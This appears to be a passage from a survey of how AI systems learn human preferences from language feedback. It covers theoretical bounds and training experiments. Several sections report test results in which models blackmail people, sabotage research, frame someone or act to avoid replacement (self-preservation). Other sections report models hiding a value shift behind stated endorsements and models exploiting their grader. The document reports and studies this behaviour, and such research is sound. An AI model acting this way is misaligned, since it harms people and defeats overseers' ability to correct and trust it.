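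| Assumption about how the agents communicate | Bits needed, at least on the order of |
|---|---|
| None | MN² log(1/ε) |
| The agents' beliefs end up closer together than a set fraction of ν | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Each bit shifts the evidence only by a limited factor, and the agents first build a shared set of starting beliefs by a particular method | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The third result also requires the agents' private information to link the possible states in a particular way. The second bound is hardly stronger than the first, because ν is at most 1 in that result. If ε is 1/2 or less, the extra term at most doubles the expression in brackets.

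Nayebi concludes from the first bound that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. But the bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. For one person and one AI with 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, it gives about 26,600 bits, ignoring constant factors, or about 2,700 words at ten bits per word. A million objectives would need about 2.7 million words, which is possible but would take one person more than seven years at 1,000 words a day. The bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective.

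The N² matters more for large groups. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves the first bound using a separate subproblem for each pair of agents, so what one pair says doesn't help another. If an AI only has to understand each of 100 people, who don't have to agree with each other, then only the 100 pairs that include the AI need to reach agreement, instead of all 5,050.

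The third bound is the one that could make alignment impractical, because D can be enormous. If 20 yes/no facts describe a state, D is about a million. However, this bound does not apply to the most efficient kind of message. In the example with three unknown conditions, a person who knows the rule can identify it with 17.3 bits. That would eliminate every other rule at once, which breaks the assumption that each bit shifts the evidence only by a limited factor.

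Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, with a number of messages at most on the order of:

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure. The same limit holds if the agents report only whether their estimates are high, medium or low. Ignoring constants, with two agents, ten objectives, and ε and δ both 0.1, the second term alone is 1.28 billion, while the first lower bound is about 130 bits. Nayebi describes the bounds as closely matching, but they match only in how they depend on D under the third set of assumptions.

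Reaching agreement also doesn't mean that the AI has learned what the person wanted. The definition compares the agents' final estimates with each other, so they would count as agreeing even if the AI had persuaded the person to accept its view.

### What the three measures count

| Measure | What it counts | Size of one reply | Does it give a minimum cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer eluder dimension | Actions whose rewards the learner may still be unable to predict | Any length | No |
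| Query dimension | Cost of separating labels, which determines how many examples are needed | One bit | Yes |
| Nayebi's bounds | Bits exchanged among all the agents | Any length, counted in bits | Yes |

The measures can rank the same kinds of feedback differently. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a traveller who writes "refundable, lands before 9 p.m., no overnight stops" gives one reply, which seems like much less feedback than 25 yes/no answers. The two are closer when measured in bits, because both must supply the 17.3 bits that identify the rule.

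A dimension can also leave out part of what determines how many examples a learner needs. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) compares classes with the same dimension when the only feedback is whether the learner's label was right. For some classes, reducing the chance of failure adds a fixed number of examples, while for others it multiplies part of the total.

### When the learner misreads the words

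A checker that makes occasional mistakes does little harm if the true hypothesis still fits best on average. But if its average loss can exceed the minimum by up to Δ, Xu and colleagues find that the bound on regret grows by an amount on the order of √Δ each round. If Δ is 0.01, that is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants. More feedback doesn't remove this term, so the bound no longer guarantees that the AI will eventually act well.

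*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which studies how to choose a language model for a user partly from the user's comments, gives a similar result. Informative comments lower its bound on regret, and misleading ones raise it "only additively". But these increases accumulate, so misleading comments that add 0.01 in every round add 10 over 1,000 rounds.

Xu and colleagues also found that, in ten hand-annotated games of Battleship, the true hypothesis was among the three that the model proposed in about 96% of steps. The other proposals could be poor. In one printed example, the model had hit the same ship at A3, A4 and A5, which shows that the ship lies along row A. One of its next hypotheses was that the ship might extend downwards, even though it was supposed to propose only hypotheses that fitted the feedback.

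In the example with 100 conditions, suppose the traveller writes "refundable" and the AI takes this to mean that the traveller can change the dates. Half of the bookings the AI accepts may then be unacceptable, as when a teacher overlooks a condition. Asking the traveller to confirm "refundable" wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both sides would agree on the word.

After reading the traveller's sentence, the AI can check for a misunderstanding by asking the traveller to label the four examples that a helpful teacher would choose for the rule it inferred. If all four labels fit the rule, the AI knows the rule after one sentence and four labels, compared with up to 25 labels without the sentence. The same test can reveal a forgotten condition. If the traveller named only two of the three conditions, they will reject an outcome that meets only those two, provided that they notice the problem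 when they see it. The AI can then find the missing condition with seven more yes/no questions. These outcomes are as artificial as the ones in the original search, so the traveller may find them hard to judge.

### Is a long reply cheap for the person who writes it?

The transfer eluder dimension counts "no" and a complete correct answer as one reply each, although they can take very different amounts of work to give. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* notes that judging a proposed label can be easier than choosing the correct one from a large set. In the trip example, a traveller giving the complete answer would have to plan the trip, which is the job they wanted the AI to do.

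Suppose the traveller needs one minute to point out the first mistake in a trip and ten minutes to find the right option for one stage. Planning the whole trip then takes 40 minutes, as does correcting all four stages one at a time. If the AI tries the options in random order, pointing out mistakes takes 19 minutes on average and at most 37, including a minute to approve the final trip. Pointing out mistakes needs the most replies of the three kinds of feedback but takes the traveller the least time.

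The result changes when people already know the answer and can state it quickly. In the example with 100 conditions, if the traveller takes a minute to write down the three requirements and a minute for each of the four test cases, the exchange takes five minutes instead of up to 25. If working out what to write takes ten minutes, the exchange takes 14. If that step takes more than 21 minutes, answering the 25 yes/no questions would be quicker.

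## Experiments that train language models on reasons and written feedback, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, tested three ways for a learner to work out what comments in ordinary language imply. The comments came from a game in which one player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect colored shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The other player could see the values and typed whatever feedback they liked. Across 104 pairs who played ten rounds each, 63% of rounds included praise or criticism, 34% included a remark about a feature, such as a color, and only 6% included advice on what the first player should have done.

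Two of the programs turned each comment into a tone, positive or negative, and a set of features it applied to. "Good job" counted in favor of every feature of the shapes just collected, while "yellow is bad" counted only against yellow. The literal program used only this information. The pragmatic program also assumed that a feature mentioned without a tone was good, and that unmentioned features didn't matter much. When new participants taught the programs live, the literal one earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic one 42.8%. A neural network trained on the earlier games earned 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, although they could also see their own scores.

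Both hand-built programs got the same kind of feedback, so the pragmatic program's extra eight points came from its assumptions about how people talk. These assumptions also affected how much the richer comments helped. When Sumers and colleagues tested one type of comment at a time, the literal program scored 38.7% with praise and criticism and 40.6% with remarks about features. The pragmatic program scored 50.4% and 58.2%, respectively.

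Modern language models already contain a lot of information about how people talk and what they usually want, which makes it harder to tell how much of a saving comes from the feedback itself. In the example with 100 candidate conditions, suppose this information can be used to narrow the conditions likely to matter to a traveller to ten. If exactly three matter and all three are among the ten, then before the traveller gives any feedback, the number of possible rules falls from 161,700 to 120 and the minimum number of yes/no answers needed falls from 18 to 7.

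### Correct choices with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to stop Claude from harming people in pursuit of its goals. In fictional test scenarios, Claude worked as an autonomous agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases.

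Anthropic had Claude generate similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%. For other versions of the dataset, the researchers gave Claude instructions while it wrote its responses, then deleted the instructions before training. In the most effective version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. These responses contained more reasoning about values, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

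| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None of the sets below | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, correct choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, correct choices with reasoning about values | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

All the transcripts based on the test showed Claude making the right choice, so the choices alone would have given a learner little basis for preferring one set to another. However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions also encouraged particular values, such as honesty and respect for rules, and these may have helped even without the explanations.

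In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. In one, a security engineer at a power company asks how far software should be able to cut network capacity without human approval. Training on these conversations worked about as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test, and it produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. Training on scenarios like the test can reduce misbehavior in the test without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

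Claude wrote the advice conversations in several steps, and Kutasov and colleagues tested leaving out one step at a time. In the final step, a new instance of Claude read each reply alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, and rewrote the reply to match it more closely. The rate of misaligned choices was 19% without this step. It was 2% without the step that improved the users' questions, which was within the margin of error of the result for the full process.

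The 28-fold reduction therefore measures text that Claude wrote, not human time. Three million tokens are roughly 2.2 million words, which would take one person about six years to write at 1,000 words a day. People supplied the constitution and the instructions for generating the data, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report how long this took. Much of the reduction came from Claude's existing ability to apply general principles to thousands of particular cases. A model that misunderstood the constitution would have written worse training data.

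### Changing what the model expects of an AI

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before any chat training. Claude wrote material about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and stories about AIs that act in line with it. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced misaligned choices by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

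This may be because the documents change how the model expects AIs to behave. A model trained on a lot of science fiction may act like the villains in it when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Models recalled the constitution better after training on documents than after training on conversations with the same content. In a smaller Claude model, the improvements in behavior lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to discourage harm.

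### Teaching the specification before the behavior

A constitution is a kind of model specification, or spec, a document that describes how developers want a model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a spec and then on conversations that followed it. Their simplest experiment shows how the documents can settle a question the conversations leave open.

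In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B trained on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, American things, or just those cheeses. Before the conversations, one copy trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art and transportation, and the second favored more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed a weaker effect.

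As in preference-based teaching, the documents lead the learner to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others. The reduction in what the learner needs comes here from information that people put into the spec, since the cheese conversations alone can't show which value is intended.

Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They tested the models as company email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could take harmful action to avoid being replaced.

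| Model | Misaligned choices at the start | After conversations with written reasoning | After documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 40 times fewer conversations for a given result, and Qwen3-32B about 60 times fewer, or 10 times fewer when the conversations included written reasoning. These figures don't count the documents themselves, which came to 41 million tokens. Replacing 80,000 conversations with 2,000 plus the documents would reduce the total amount of training text only if the 78,000 conversations saved averaged more than about 525 tokens each. When trained on the largest numbers of conversations with reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

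Another experiment compared giving reasons with giving more detailed rules. Three specs contained the same five rules. One only stated them, one also explained them, and one divided them into many subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Both additions made the models safer. The explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Some of the benefit of a spec with reasons may therefore come from its extra detail.

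### When later examples disagree with the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training can undo this effect. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which sets out who is qualified and whose turn it is, or it can pick the cheapest crew. They trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

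A learner looking for a rule that fits every example would make the same change, because "pick the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fails on 164, or 2%. But 2% of the examples in a real dataset could easily be mistakes. In the RLHF projects that Freedman and colleagues cite, annotators and researchers disagreed far more than 2% of the time.

Asking the model about its values didn't reveal the change. It now mostly chose the cheapest crew, but its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

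The documents were also less effective for rules that the later examples didn't demonstrate. The examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that hadn't read about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. Reading about the charter raised another Gemma model's use of it by only 8 percentage points when the later training used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, compared with 34 when it used worked examples.

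OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a largely negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs behaving well, and another copy on the same amount of text about AIs behaving badly. After training in reasoning, the two copies scored about the same overall on realistic tests. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on text about bad behavior scored higher. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results, because OpenAI didn't use documents about a spec, and it left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

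Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, reports more mixed results for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations improved the model on every alignment test, and training on documents improved it on most. Early versions of the model learned to list the intended traits before they reliably showed them. The researchers also spent many weeks of staff time on the documents before getting good results, and token counts don't include that work.

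Google DeepMind tried to train a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model started asking for clarification of questions like "What is 1+1?" Examples meant to show when a rule applies may teach the learner only how often the behavior occurs.

### Written assessments from an expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks that only an expert can judge well. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, took the place of human experts and wrote a detailed assessment and a score for each piece of work.

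An expert could score everything the model produces during training, but this takes on the order of 100,000 assessments. Ye and Benton instead used a cheaper grader based on the same model they were training. As training continues, the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so its scores go up while the quality of its work goes down. The researchers therefore updated the grader from time to time with new expert assessments.

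The table shows how much of the improvement from full expert scoring each method achieved, and how many fewer expert assessments it used.

| How the grader learned | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| From its original instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| From expert feedback added to its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on expert assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

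The first row shows how much the models already knew. Haiku 4.5 achieved more than a third of the possible improvement with a grader that had learned nothing from the expert, although the researchers used the expert to decide when to stop training. Adding expert feedback to the grader's instructions did not improve the result further. Qwen3-8B's own judgement was much less useful, so the expert's feedback made a larger difference.

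The savings in the last row don't all come from the written feedback, because any good grader reduces the number of outputs the expert has to assess. A better test is to train a grader on the expert's scores alone. Ye and Benton tried this for Qwen3-8B, using as many assessments as the version that achieved the full improvement, and the model began exploiting the grader within 200 training steps of every update. In another test, graders trained on the written comments without the scores did as well as graders trained on both. Comments therefore seem more useful than scores, but the grader trained with comments also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the grader trained only on scores produced a number directly.

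Whether the method would save a human expert's time depends on how long the comments take to write. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to read and comment on a piece of work, but two minutes to read and score it. Commenting on a third of the pieces would then take longer than scoring them all, while commenting on a tenth would take half as long.

### Comparing feedback types under the same conditions

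Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, including walking, driving and moving objects with a robot arm. A program generated 10,000 items of each kind:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two short stretches of behavior
- demonstrations
- corrections, which showed a better way to continue
- descriptions, which gave the average reward for a group of similar situations
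- comparisons of two such groups

The two kinds of feedback about groups of situations generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Descriptions were also more robust to errors that the researchers added. Comparisons of behavior often worked no better than other kinds of feedback, and sometimes worse.

The test used equal numbers of each kind of feedback, which favored descriptions because each one contained more information. A comparison carries at most one bit and a rating about 3.3 bits, while a description gave a number taken directly from the true reward function. To give one, a person would have to say something like "situations of this kind are worth 3.7 points". Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect, and they didn't measure human effort.

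*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) controls for human time by having participants spend 21 minutes with each of two tools. One showed them pairs of behaviors, and the other let them explore and compare whole groups. The group tool led to an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pair tool, and did better in seven of ten sessions. With so few sessions, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

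A learner can also use what it already knows to help the teacher give better feedback. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by comparing its movements. In some rounds, the robot started with information about which features it had learned well from earlier demonstrations, which were still unclear and which were irrelevant. In some rounds, it told people which unclear feature to focus on, such as the distance to a person. After ten comparisons, each kind of help had significantly improved what the robot learned, and the two together helped more than expected from their separate effects. The researchers gave the robot correct information about the features, so real systems may benefit less.

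Telling people what to focus on also made the task feel like less work. But in simulations with one unclear feature, the benefit peaked early, then declined. The answers showed how people felt about that feature, but not how to balance it against the others.

Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with another group of 12, who had guided a robot's arm by hand to correct its movements. On a standard workload scale, physical demand was 3.8 for answering comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Excluding physical demand, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, too close to show that comparisons took less mental effort.
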